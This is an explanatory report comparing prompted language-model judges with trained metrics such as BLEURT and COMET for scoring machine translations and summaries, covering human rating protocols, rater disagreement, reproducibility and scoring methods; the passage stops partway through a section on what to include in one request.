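# Language models as judges of generated text: consistency and agreement with people, compared with trained metrics such as BLEURT and COMET

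## Scoring generated text automatically

Automatic evaluation of generated text uses a computer program instead of a person to score the quality of machine-written text, such as a translation, a summary or a rewritten sentence. Developers use the scores to compare systems and to check whether a change to a system helped. Since 2023 the scoring program has often been a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, told in plain words to rate a text. Older programs count the words a text shares with a reference text, or run a neural network trained on human ratings.

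Generated text is hard to score automatically because a task such as translation has many correct answers, and nobody can list them all. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a large study of how people rate translations, calls the set of correct answers "large and usually unknown". The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) makes the same point about summaries and chatbot replies. Two good summaries of one document, for example, may have few sentences in common.

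A bilingual reader can tell whether an unfamiliar translation is any good, but human rating takes a lot of time and money. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of rating 10,000 segments (sentences or short passages) translated from English into Russian. One pass by professional linguists under a detailed protocol would cost about $48,920 and take about 3,542 hours. Native speakers without training in translation would cost about $6,500, and the language model GPT-5.4, with one request per segment, would cost $85. Lighter protocols narrow the gap but don't close it. Developers now release new models every month, and Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that nobody can run new human studies at that pace.

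### Three families of automatic judge

One example from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate all three families. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs competitions for translation systems and for the programs that score them. The Italian source is "Non parliamo italiano", and a correct translation is "We don't speak Italian." The translation to be scored is "I don't speak Spanish!", which gets both the speaker and the language wrong.

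Overlap metrics, which came first, count what the output has in common with a reference, a version written by a person. BLEU, from 2002, counts the words and short word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE, from 2004 and common in work on summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output instead. chrF, from 2015, counts sequences of characters rather than words, so it gives partial credit for a word with a different ending.

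Overlap metrics penalize correct wording that differs from the reference. Suppose the reference is "We don't speak Italian". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the wrong translation "I don't speak Spanish" shares two of its four words with the reference and one of its three word pairs ("don't speak"). The clumsy but correct "Italian isn't a language we speak" also shares half its words, three of six, but none of its five word pairs. A count of word pairs therefore ranks the wrong translation above the correct one. BLEU also counts sequences of three and four words, but neither translation shares any with the reference. chrF would even count the "an" in "Spanish" as a small match with "Italian". Overlap metrics need little computation and no training, and many such accidents cancel out over thousands of sentences, but the penalty on correct wording is built into the method.

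BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, are neural networks trained on human quality ratings to predict the score a person would give a new text. Google's MetricX came later. The version of COMET used as a baseline at WMT in 2025 takes in the source, the translation and the reference, and was trained on ratings from earlier WMT campaigns. A related model, CometKiwi, works without the reference. A trained metric should give "I don't speak Spanish!" a low score, which Lavie and colleagues illustrate with 25 percent. The basic versions don't explain their scores. They also depend on the ratings they were trained on, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) lists weak performance on unfamiliar languages and subject areas among the main limits of trained metrics.

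The third family is the prompted judge, a general language model that is given the source, the translation and an instruction to score the translation against the source. It has not been trained on human scores for this task. The approach took hold in translation in 2023 with GEMBA. Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a short template, and the resulting scores ranked translation systems about as well as the best metrics then available. A prompted judge might also give the Italian example a 25, but it writes the number as text and, on request, will add that the translation names the wrong language. For the 2025 campaign, the WMT organizers gave twelve general models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, the same template with no scored examples.

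### How people rate

Trained metrics learn from human ratings, and researchers test all three families against these ratings. Translation research has the most elaborate methods for collecting them, three of which are widely used.

The simplest method is direct assessment, in which a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100 with a slider. WMT made it the official method in 2017, after experiments with five-point scales and with ranking several translations. It is quick, and the raters need not be experts (at WMT most were not). However, a score doesn't show what was wrong with the text, and scores vary so much that organizers need many of them for each system.

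Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores a translation from a list of errors rather than an overall impression. Professional translators highlight each error, assign it to a category such as accuracy or fluency, and mark it as major or minor. In the version that Freitag and colleagues proposed and WMT adopted, a major error carries a penalty of 5 points and a minor error 1 point. The penalty is only 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, because such errors rarely affect meaning and are easy to correct automatically, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyze. Freitag and colleagues tested weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable system rankings with the ability to distinguish between systems.

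Suppose a rater marks "Spanish" as a major error, "I" for "we" as a minor one, and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error. The penalty is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. Another rater might mark "I" as a major error too, since it changes who is speaking, and the penalty would then be 10.1.

The MQM formula can also give a longer text a worse score when the translation is no worse. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a segment with two major errors, which scores −10 (many researchers write the penalty as a negative number). The same segment pasted in twice scores −20. The paper's own protocol, ESA, keeps the highlighting and the two levels of severity but drops the error categories, and the rater sets the final score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. For example, one rater gave 70 to a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension"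 that used the verb for entering data into a computer, after marking the mistake twice because it affected two words. In the paper's comparison on English–German translation, the typical ESA rater took 34 seconds per segment and the typical MQM rater 49. ESA also doesn't require raters with MQM training, who can cost twice as much.

At WMT in 2025, fourteen language pairs had ESA ratings and two had MQM. The raters' slider had four labels: 0 for broken, 33 for flawed, 66 for good and 100 for perfect. WMT (2026) announced that it would judge that year's automatic scores against a variant called contrastive ESA. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduced this variant, which shows raters several translations of the same document side by side. With three translations at a time, the average time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54, and raters agreed with one another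 somewhat better.

### Raters disagree

Human raters do not agree well on the scores of individual translations. In trials that Zouhar and colleagues ran with professional English-to-Japanese translators, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 13 to 20 points on average, on a 100-point scale. When the same rater scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by 6 to 14 points. These differences are large compared with the differences between systems that evaluation has to detect. In the main trial, when raters saw one translation at a time, the average scores of the first and ninth of the ten systems were 14 points apart, while two raters scoring the same translation typically differed by 20. The ranking of systems is usable only because scores are averaged over many segments.

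Other measures give similar results. Kocmi and colleagues had raters redo the same documents after two months. The correlation between a rater's old and new scores was 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the study by Popov and colleagues, professional linguists picked the same translation as the better of two about 75 percent of the time. Almaghout and colleagues used a coefficient of agreement for which researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The raters at WMT 2025 fell below that threshold for nearly every language pair, though Almaghout and colleagues add that it may be unrealistic for such a subjective task, which seems fair.

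Disagreement between raters limits how closely any automatic judge can match them. If one rater gives a translation 60 and another gives it 80, any score will be off by at least 10 points on average. A judge that agrees imperfectly with people may therefore be about as good as the ratings allow. A judge whose scores are less noisy than the raters' can still agree with each rater more closely than the raters agree with each other. Almaghout and colleagues found this for some language pairs. Because it proves little when the human ratings are so unreliable, they warn against concluding that the model could replace the raters.

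Some of the disagreement between raters is systematic, because ratings depend heavily on who gives them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* reports that crowd workers scoring nine Chinese–English outputs for WMT in 2020 ranked a professional human translation last, while professional translators using MQM ranked it above every machine translation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares two groups of raters who followed the same ESA protocol. WMT's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on a segment and marked 0.65 errors, while a better-qualified group spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Agreement with human ratings therefore always means agreement with particular people under particular instructions, and a judge that perfectly matched the 2020 crowd workers would also have wrongly ranked the human translation last.

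### Repeatable and right

We can ask two questions about any automatic judge. The first is whether it gives the same text the same score when it scores it again, which this report calls self-consistency. The second is whether its scores follow human ratings, which tests correctness as far as human ratings can establish it.

A scorer can be consistent without agreeing with people. The count of shared word pairs is the clearest example. Every time it is run, it gives one in three to the incorrect sentence "I don't speak Spanish" and zero to the correct "Italian isn't a language we speak", so it consistently ranks the incorrect sentence higher.

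Prompted judges can fail in the same way, but less visibly. Almaghout and colleagues had four language models score translations from English into Egyptian Arabic at temperature 0, where a model picks the most likely next word instead of sampling at random. About 60 percent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian. The instructions told both human raters and models to give zero for the wrong variety. The human raters did so, with unusually close agreement. The models consistently gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. The study did not send the same translation to a model twice, so it does not measure self-consistency. But the error recurred across translations and in models from different developers, so asking a model again probably would not correct it.

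A judge's individual scores can also be unreliable but right on average. For example, it might give a translation 60, then 80, then 70, where careful raters settle on 70. This is random error, which changes from one call to the next, and averaging repeated scores reduces it. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic error, which recurs on every call, as with the Arabic translations.

Agreement with human ratings also has to be measured at two levels. System-level agreement is about which of several text-generating systems is better overall, after averaging each system's scores. Sample-level agreement, which translation researchers call segment-level, is about which outputs are better for the same input. Results can differ between the two levels. At WMT in 2025, the strongest prompted models were among the best judges of whole systems but did worse than chrF on individual segments.

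## How trained metrics such as BLEURT and COMET produce a score

In a trained metric, a large neural network called an encoder first converts the texts into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that capture some of their wording and meaning. A much smaller network then converts the vectors into a single score. Human ratings are too scarce to train an encoder from scratch, so developers start with one already trained on ordinary text and use the ratings to adjust it, a process called fine-tuning.

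### BLEURT

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, built a metric for English text on BERT, an encoder that Google had trained to fill in words missing from sentences. BERT takes in the reference and the candidate (the text to score) together, as one sequence. Each of its layers updates the vector of every word using the vectors of all the other words, in both sentences. A marker at the front of the sequence has a vector too, and BLEURT uses the final version of that vector as a summary of the pair. The last step is a weighted sum:

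ŷ = W·v + b

Here, v is the marker's vector, W is a list of weights, b is a constant, and ŷ is the predicted rating. The calculation does not use the source text.

Training adjusts W, b and BERT's own parameters until the predictions come close to the human ratings. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is the mean squared error over N rated examples:

loss = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the human rating of example i. If two raters give a translation 60 and 80, a prediction of 70 has a loss of 100, while a prediction of 60 or 80 has a loss of 200. Squared error therefore pulls the score toward the average rating, which smooths out disagreement between raters but keeps any bias they share.

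A few thousand human ratings are not much for a network of BERT's size, so Sellam and colleagues added a training stage before fitting BLEURT to the ratings. They took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million altered copies. They made some copies by blanking out words and having BERT refill them, some by machine-translating the segment into another language and back, and some by deleting words at random. Programs then labelled each pair of original and copy with its BLEU and ROUGE scores, the probability that one sentence was a round-trip translation of the other, a classifier's prediction of whether one contradicted the other, and a few similar signals. In the added stage, BLEURT learned to predict all these labels.

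The extra stage matters most when translations improve after the ratings were collected. To simulate this, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on low-rated translations from WMT 2017 and tested it on high-rated ones. As the gap in quality between training and test translations widened, the version without the extra stage soon agreed with human ratings less well than BLEU did. The full version fell behind the older metrics only in the most extreme setting, with 11.9 percent of the original 5,344 training examples. Using BLEU and ROUGE scores as labels in the extra stage made the finished metric worse on the 2017 data.

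### COMET and CometKiwi

COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, uses the source as well as the reference. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, started from XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on many languages, which makes it possible to compare an Italian sentence with an English one. The encoder processes the source, the candidate and the reference separately. For each word, COMET takes a weighted average of the vectors from the different layers, and then it averages over the words. The result is one vector per text: s for the source, h for the candidate (the "hypothesis") and r for the reference. COMET joins them into a longer list:

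x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

The sign ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position, and the bars remove minus signs. If h begins with 0.2 and 0.9, and r with 0.3 and 0.5, then h⊙r begins with 0.06 and 0.45, and |h−r| with 0.1 and 0.4. These products and differences show where the candidate differs from the other two texts. A small network turns x into the score, and training again minimizes the mean squared error. Only the new parts change during the first pass through the data. After that the encoder changes too, but more slowly, so it keeps what it learned from ordinary text.

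The same design can be trained on different kinds of judgment. Rei and colleagues fitted one version to the amount of editing that translations needed and another to 12,000 MQM scores from customer-support chats. A third version learned from pairs of better and worse translations. Training moves the better translation's vector closer to those of the source and the reference than the worse one's. A translation's score then depends on its distances from the source and the reference, without a scoring network.

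The name COMET-22 can refer to a metric that combines two networks or to the first network alone. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) presents the combined metric, which was entered at WMT. Its first network is a COMET model of the kind just described, fitted to direct assessments, and its second is fitted to MQM annotations. The second network joins the texts before encoding them and also labels each word as good or bad. Together the networks produce five scores, and the final score is a weighted average of these, with weights tuned to the language pair. When researchers run COMET-22, they usually use a checkpoint (a saved set of trained parameters) that contains only the first network.

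*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) scores a translation without a reference. It feeds the source and the translation into the encoder as one sequence, much as BLEURT does with the reference and candidate, so the encoder can relate words across the two languages. A two-layer network then turns the vector at the first position into a score. Training uses references in the first phase, on 657,000 direct assessments, but not in the second. Some versions also predict which words are wrong, with a loss that adds a penalty for mislabelled words to the squared error of the score.

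Leaving out the reference can even help a metric detect errors. The *COMET-22* paper tested metrics on translations with a small but serious alteration, such as a changed number or name. CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, caught these errors more reliably than COMET-22, which does. Rei and colleagues suspect that a metric with a reference relies on shared wording, and a translation with one wrong digit shares nearly all its words with the reference.

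### Error spans and larger models

*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) uses one encoder both to score the quality of a sentence and to label each piece of a word as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on the two tasks, and the weighting changes across three phases.

When a reference is available, xCOMET runs three times: with the source, with the reference, and with both. It also converts the errors it has marked into a fourth score. A minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 10, and the score is (25 − total)/25, or 0 if the total reaches 25. Take "I don't speak Spanish!" again, and suppose xCOMET marks "Spanish" as a major error and both "I" and the exclamation mark as minor ones. The total is 7 and the fourth score is 18/25 = 0.72, which is generous for a sentence that gets nearly everything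 wrong. If the three direct scores are 0.36 with the source, 0.30 with the reference and 0.30 with both, the fixed weights give

0.36 × 1/9 + 0.30 × 1/3 + 0.30 × 1/3 + 0.72 × 2/9 = 0.40.

xCOMET comes in versions with 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters. MetricX-25, the metric Juraska and colleagues built for WMT 2025, starts from Gemma 3 12B, a general language model with 12 billion parameters. They converted the model from a text generator into an encoder and put a scoring layer on top. The first stage of fine-tuning used direct assessments, rescaled to even out differences between raters. The second used equal parts of direct assessments and MQM scores. Both stages included some artificial examples of bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

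MetricX-25 also takes as input the names of the languages and a label for the type of score wanted, "MQM" or "ESA", so a single network can predict both types for the same translation. On validation data, it predicted each type about as well as networks trained for that type alone.

A trained metric differs from a prompted judge in that developers have fitted its parameters to human scores. Size doesn't distinguish them, because a trained metric can also be built on a large language model. Using human ratings to choose a prompt doesn't make a judge a trained metric. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, used rated translations to select a prompt for GPT-5.4 but didn't change the model's parameters, so Pterodactyl is a prompted judge.

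### When identical texts get identical scores

A trained metric scores a text through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are fixed after training and it makes no random choices, so the same inputs give the same score. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, ran COMET-22 twice on the same GPU and got identical scores. Scoring 64 segments at a time instead of one changed the scores by an average of 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moving to a CPU changed them by 0.0000004. These differences come from rounding and have no practical effect.

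Other changes in the set-up affect the score far more. Someone using the outdated Python 3.7 automatically gets an old version of the COMET software. With the same checkpoint and the same translations, the old version gave one commercial system 0.796 for English–German, while the current version gave it 0.837. For English–Chinese, the old version's score was too high, at 0.911 instead of 0.862. By comparison, the top three English–German systems of WMT 2019 were within 0.003 of each other on COMET-22.

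Lower numerical precision can do similar damage. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 left COMET's average scores unchanged to three decimal places. Storing them in 8 bits, which saves memory and time, raised the average English–German score from 0.822 to 0.852 but made the metric much worse at ranking systems. COMET put 88.5 percent of system pairs in the same order as human raters did at full precision, but only 38.5 percent at 8 bits, which is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

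A COMET score also depends on which checkpoint, or trained model, produced it. Unbabel changed the default model when it released version 2.0 of its software, so an update could switch a user to a different metric. Of 417 papers that Zouhar, Chen and colleagues examined, at least 50 reported COMET scores without specifying the model. They offer a small program, sacreCOMET, that prints the software versions, model and precision for authors to include with their results.

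For scores to be comparable, the inputs other than the translations must also match. xCOMET and MetricX-25 accept translations with or without a reference, but they calculate the score differently without one. Rewording the reference also changes the score. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the WMT 2019 references with paraphrases, the best English–German system's score fell from 0.869 to 0.818. The other systems' scores fell by similar amounts, so the ranking hardly changed.

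Repeatable scores can still be systematically wrong. COMET-22 gave empty translations an average of 0.335 for English–German and 0.392 for English–Chinese, although they would score 0 on the human scale. When the task was to translate into Russian, it gave Ukrainian output 0.797, compared with 0.853 for the correct Russian output. The paper recommends setting the scores of empty translations and translations in the wrong language to 0 before averaging.

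### Habits inherited from the ratings

A metric trained on human ratings also picks up patterns in them that are unrelated to the text being scored. In the WMT data up to 2023, the average human rating (direct assessment) was 0.51 for German–Czech and 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali, partly because different systems had competed in different years. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues tested whether COMET picks up such differences by retraining it without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German examples. Its average score for a fixed set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A COMET score of 0.80 in one language pair therefore doesn't mean the same quality as 0.80 in another, and averages across languages are hard to interpret.

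In another experiment, they put the year of origin in front of every translation in the training data. Ratings in that data were higher in 2021 than in 2019. The retrained metric then gave the same test translations an average score of 0.737 with the label "2019" and 0.749 with the label "2021". The set-up is artificial, but a metric could also learn to associate a style or subject with higher ratings, and developers who tune a translation system to raise its COMET score may end up exploiting that association.

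Languages with few or no human ratings are also a problem for trained metrics, though a small number of rated examples can help. Adding 500 rated examples for each of four language pairs that had no official training data raised one CometKiwi version's correlation with human ratings by 0.012 to 0.034.

### Unfamiliar subject areas

Most public ratings come from WMT, whose subject areas, such as news, recur from year to year. A metric trained on one campaign and tested on the next may therefore look more reliable than it would be elsewhere. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this on biomedical texts. Linguists experienced with medical texts gave about 25,000 MQM judgments on translations from 21 systems in 11 language pairs. The study then used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, to compare each metric's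 agreement with people on these texts and on WMT's.

The two sets of translations differ in difficulty, so the raw correlations cannot be compared directly. The study therefore used the average of three overlap metrics (BLEU, chrF and TER) as a baseline. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. The last two columns below give each metric's lead over that baseline.

| Metric | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Lead, WMT | Lead, biomedical |
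|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BLEU, chrF and TER | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| COMET-22 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| GEMBA | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

COMET-22 lost more than a third of its lead, and BLEURT did worse than counting words. BERTScore, which compares word vectors from a ready-made encoder and uses no human ratings, lost much less. The most accurate metric on the biomedical texts, at 0.284, was still a version of COMET, the 2021 model fitted to direct assessments.

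The overlap metrics are an imperfect baseline. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues assume that they work equally well in any subject area, but between the two sets BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. Retraining gives better evidence that the ratings are at fault. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgments to COMET's training data raised its correlation on the biomedical texts from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Training the encoder on more biomedical text without ratings improved BERTScore but not COMET.

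Prompted judges can also be affected. GEMBA, run here on a GPT-3.5 model, lost its entire lead. Zouhar and colleagues could not explain why, because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data.

*LocQE* (2026) adapts reference-free scoring to localisation, the tailoring of products to a local market, by using translations that people have corrected. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings, citing WMT's 2025 results and its own internal evaluation. For its main tests, Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol as a prompted judge. Quality drift of the kind simulated for BLEURT could be part of the reason for the weaker correlation, since these metrics were trained mostly on ratings of older and weaker translations. Trained metrics are still in use, however. Cohere reports xCOMET scores on a second, easier test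 set, and Garland and Berger chose CometKiwi and xCOMET as the baselines for their 2026 system.

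## How a prompted language model produces a score

A prompted judge generates its score as text, whereas BLEURT and COMET use a scoring layer. A program then finds the score in the text and converts it to a number. Designers can instead calculate a score from the model's probabilities or from a list of errors.

### From prompt to number

*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) presents the GEMBA prompts. The main one imitates direct assessment, using a template with blanks for the two languages, the source, the translation and, optionally, a reference. For the Italian example, a program fills in "Italian", "English", "Non parliamo italiano" and "I don't speak Spanish!". The fixed wording is an instruction to score the translation from 0 to 100, where zero means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar".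 The template ends with "Score:", so the obvious continuation is a number.

The model continues the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature 0 the software picks the most likely token, perhaps "25", and another program converts that text into a number. GEMBA sends a separate request for each segment, without the surrounding sentences, and averages the segment scores to score the whole system.

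ChatGPT and GPT-3.5-turbo often added an explanation after the score, so the program keeps only the first number. A variant of the prompt that asks for one to five stars needs more elaborate handling, because a model can write two stars as "2", "two", "two stars" or two asterisks. Models also sometimes gave the rating in Chinese when the target language was Chinese.

If a reply contains no valid score, the program raises the temperature, which makes the next reply more random, and asks again until it gets one. Such replies were rare from the better models. With the main prompt and a reference, ChatGPT needed another attempt for 565 of 106,758 requests, and GPT-4 never did. Scores obtained this way depend partly on chance, but there were too few to affect a system's average much.

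Small models could not do the task, and GPT-3.5 was the first model to produce usable scores. Ada, a small version of GPT-3, answered one request by writing its own scale, on which 1 meant "perfect meaning and grammar" and 2 meant "excellent meaning". Two somewhat larger versions usually produced numbers with the main prompt, but they ranked translation systems little better than chance.

### Choosing a scale

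Kocmi and Federmann tested four prompts. Two use a scale from 0 to 100, and one of these also describes the levels in between. In the third, the model gives a star rating. In the fourth, it picks one of five labels, from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect translation", which a program converts to a number from 0 to 4. The table gives GPT-4's results against human MQM ratings, first with a reference and then without. The middle column shows how many pairs of systems the scores rank correctly, and the last shows the correlation on individual Chinese–English segments (Kendall's tau).

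| Prompt | System pairs in the right order | Segment-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 89.8% / 87.6% | 0.38 / 0.41 |
| 0 to 100, levels described | 88.7% / 89.1% | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| One to five stars | 91.2% / 89.1% | 0.38 / 0.40 |
| Five labels | 89.1% / 91.2% | 0.27 / 0.31 |

The choice of prompt made little difference to how well GPT-4 ranked systems, but the labels did clearly worse on individual segments. Having only five levels can't fully explain this, since the star prompt also has five. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, was more sensitive to the wording. Without a reference, it ordered 62.0 percent of system pairs correctly with the labels and at least 84 percent with each of the other prompts.

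Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three numerical scales in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, including summaries and chatbot replies, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike an ordinary correlation, drops when one side consistently scores higher than the other. The intraclass correlation between the models' average score and the students' was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

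These figures are weak grounds for always using a 0–5 scale, because the best scale varied by task and each type of task had only 25 items. The 0–10 scale, the worst overall, was the best for chatbot replies, and 0–100 was the best for judging whether two sentences mean the same. A model's scores on different scales also don't convert neatly into one another, so a 4 out of 5 from one study is not the same as an 80 out of 100 from another. After rescaling, the agreement between a model's own scores on the three scales averaged 0.958 for questions about moral choices but only 0.740 for chatbot replies.

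### Why so many translations score 95

GPT-4 used very little of the 100-point scale. With the main GEMBA prompt and no reference, 60.6 percent of its scores were 95, 14.1 percent were 100, and 13.0 percent were 90. Nearly all the rest were lower multiples of five. With a reference, 53.3 percent were still 95. Kocmi and Federmann point out that many of the translations were good, which would explain high scores but not why so many were the same number.

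Because the scores bunch together, they often tie. Two scores drawn at random from this distribution would be equal about 41 percent of the time, nearly always because both were 95. Two translations of the same sentence probably tie more often than that, since most systems translate an easy sentence well. A tie doesn't show which translation is better, and Kocmi and Federmann suspect that ties lowered GPT-4's correlation with human ratings on individual segments.

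Two systems can have different average scores even when many of their segments tie. Suppose one system gets 95 on 70 percent of its segments and 80 on the rest, while a second gets 95 on 60 percent and 80 on the rest. Their averages are 90.5 and 89.0. The averages depend on how often each system falls short of 95, and over about 2,000 segments that frequency can separate systems well. Kocmi and Federmann found no ties between systems.

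A finer scale doesn't always reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o scored pairs of chatbot responses, one response per request. It gave both responses the same score in 17 percent of pairs on a 9-point scale and in 20 percent on a 99-point scale. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the 99-point scale reduced ties from 35 to 24 percent.

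In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) plotted the scores of WMT's 2025 human raters and found clusters at certain round values, much as in language models' scores. Trained metrics such as COMET spread their scores smoothly.

### Using the probabilities behind the number

The written number leaves out most of what the model calculated. A model that is almost certain of a 4 and one that is torn between 4 and 5 may both write "4". *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a method for judging summaries and chatbot replies, keeps this information by taking the expected value, which is the sum of each possible score times its probability:

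score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. The expected value is

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1.

For a second summary, the probabilities of scores 3, 4 and 5 might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives an expected score of 3.7. At temperature 0 the model would write "4" for both summaries, but their expected scores differ. Liu and colleagues noticed that models mostly wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, and that one number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated.

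GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 replies at temperature 1. If 4 of the replies are "3", 10 are "4" and 6 are "5", the score is their average, 4.1. On a set of news summaries, using the probabilities raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-4's Kendall's tau was higher without the probabilities (0.446 against 0.418), which Liu and colleagues attribute to how that statistic handles ties.

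Wang and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on four models and with several ways of prompting. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the expected value was more accurate than the most likely score at identifying the response people preferred. When the models scored one response at a time without giving an explanation, using the expected value raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 percent. Where GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on the 9-point scale, the expected values still favored the right response 72 percent of the time. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, or enough repeated requests to estimate them.

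*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) uses probabilities without asking for a score at all. The prompt tells the model to produce a good text, for example "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text", and gives the source. A program then puts the summary to be judged where the model's answer would go and looks up how likely the model was to write it:

score = Σ wₜ log p(hₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

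Here hₜ is the token at position t and wₜ is its weight, which Fu and colleagues set equal for all tokens. For a two-token text with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the natural logarithms are −0.69 and −1.61, and with weights of one half the score is −1.15. If the second token had a probability of 0.02, the score would fall to −2.30.

Changing the instruction changes what the score measures, so the same model can assess fluency, relevance or factual accuracy. But likelihood is only a proxy for quality, so a correct summary in unusual words can score worse than a bland one. Models that are better assistants are also not always better at scoring text. A GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback did worse than an earlier version in most of the tests.

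### Counting errors

Another method is to have the model list the errors and a program calculate the score from them. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) adapts the instructions for human MQM raters into a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt names the error categories and three severity levels. Critical errors prevent understanding, major errors disrupt the flow but leave the meaning recoverable, and minor errors neither disrupt the flow nor prevent understanding. The prompt also includes three example translations with their errors marked, which are the same for every language pair.

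One of the examples is a Czech translation of a news sentence about talks in Vienna. It has two major errors, repeating "in Vienna" and leaving out "stop-start", and one minor error, an unsuitable word for the two sides. With weights of 25 for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one, the penalty is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. Anyone who disagrees with the score can see which errors caused it. Ties are still common because every translation with no marked errors gets the same score.

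A single item in the prompt's list of error categories can change the result. An early version of the prompt included "locale convention", meant for problems such as a wrong date format. GPT-3.5-turbo put 32 percent of all its errors in this category, including the word "Euros" in a correct English translation of a Czech sentence about a €16.50 entrance fee. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these errors moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. The judge then ordered more system pairs correctly for Czech and German (83.0 percent instead of 81.3), but fewer on WMT's 2022 data (86.5 instead of 89.8). They still left the category out because the model was not using it as intended.

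The exact weights seem to matter less. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the GEMBA-MQM method to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Changing the weights shifted the two largest models' agreement with human ratings by an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 100. Having a model convert its own list of errors into a score was no better than adding up the weights. When a second model did the conversion, the results were close to that model's results on its own, so it is hard to tell whether the list contributed anything.

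The lists of errors can be unreliable. Zhan and colleagues found that reasoning models marked errors in translations that people had considered error-free. Guttmann and colleagues prompted small open models to produce a list of errors, corrections, a revised translation and a score from 0 to 100 in a single reply. A program then deleted duplicates and every error whose quoted words did not occur in the translation. For Czech–German, this removed half of the 44,099 errors listed by a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, but only 7 percent of those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Even after this clean-up, few of the errors the small models listed matched those marked by people. Their average scores nevertheless ranked whole translation systems well.

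### What to put in one request

Including a reference does not always help. In GEMBA's tests with GPT-4, it improved the correlation on individual segments for English–German but reduced it for English–Russian and Chinese–English. Zhan and colleagues found that the effect depends on the size of the model. They combined system-level and segment-level agreement into one score out of 100:

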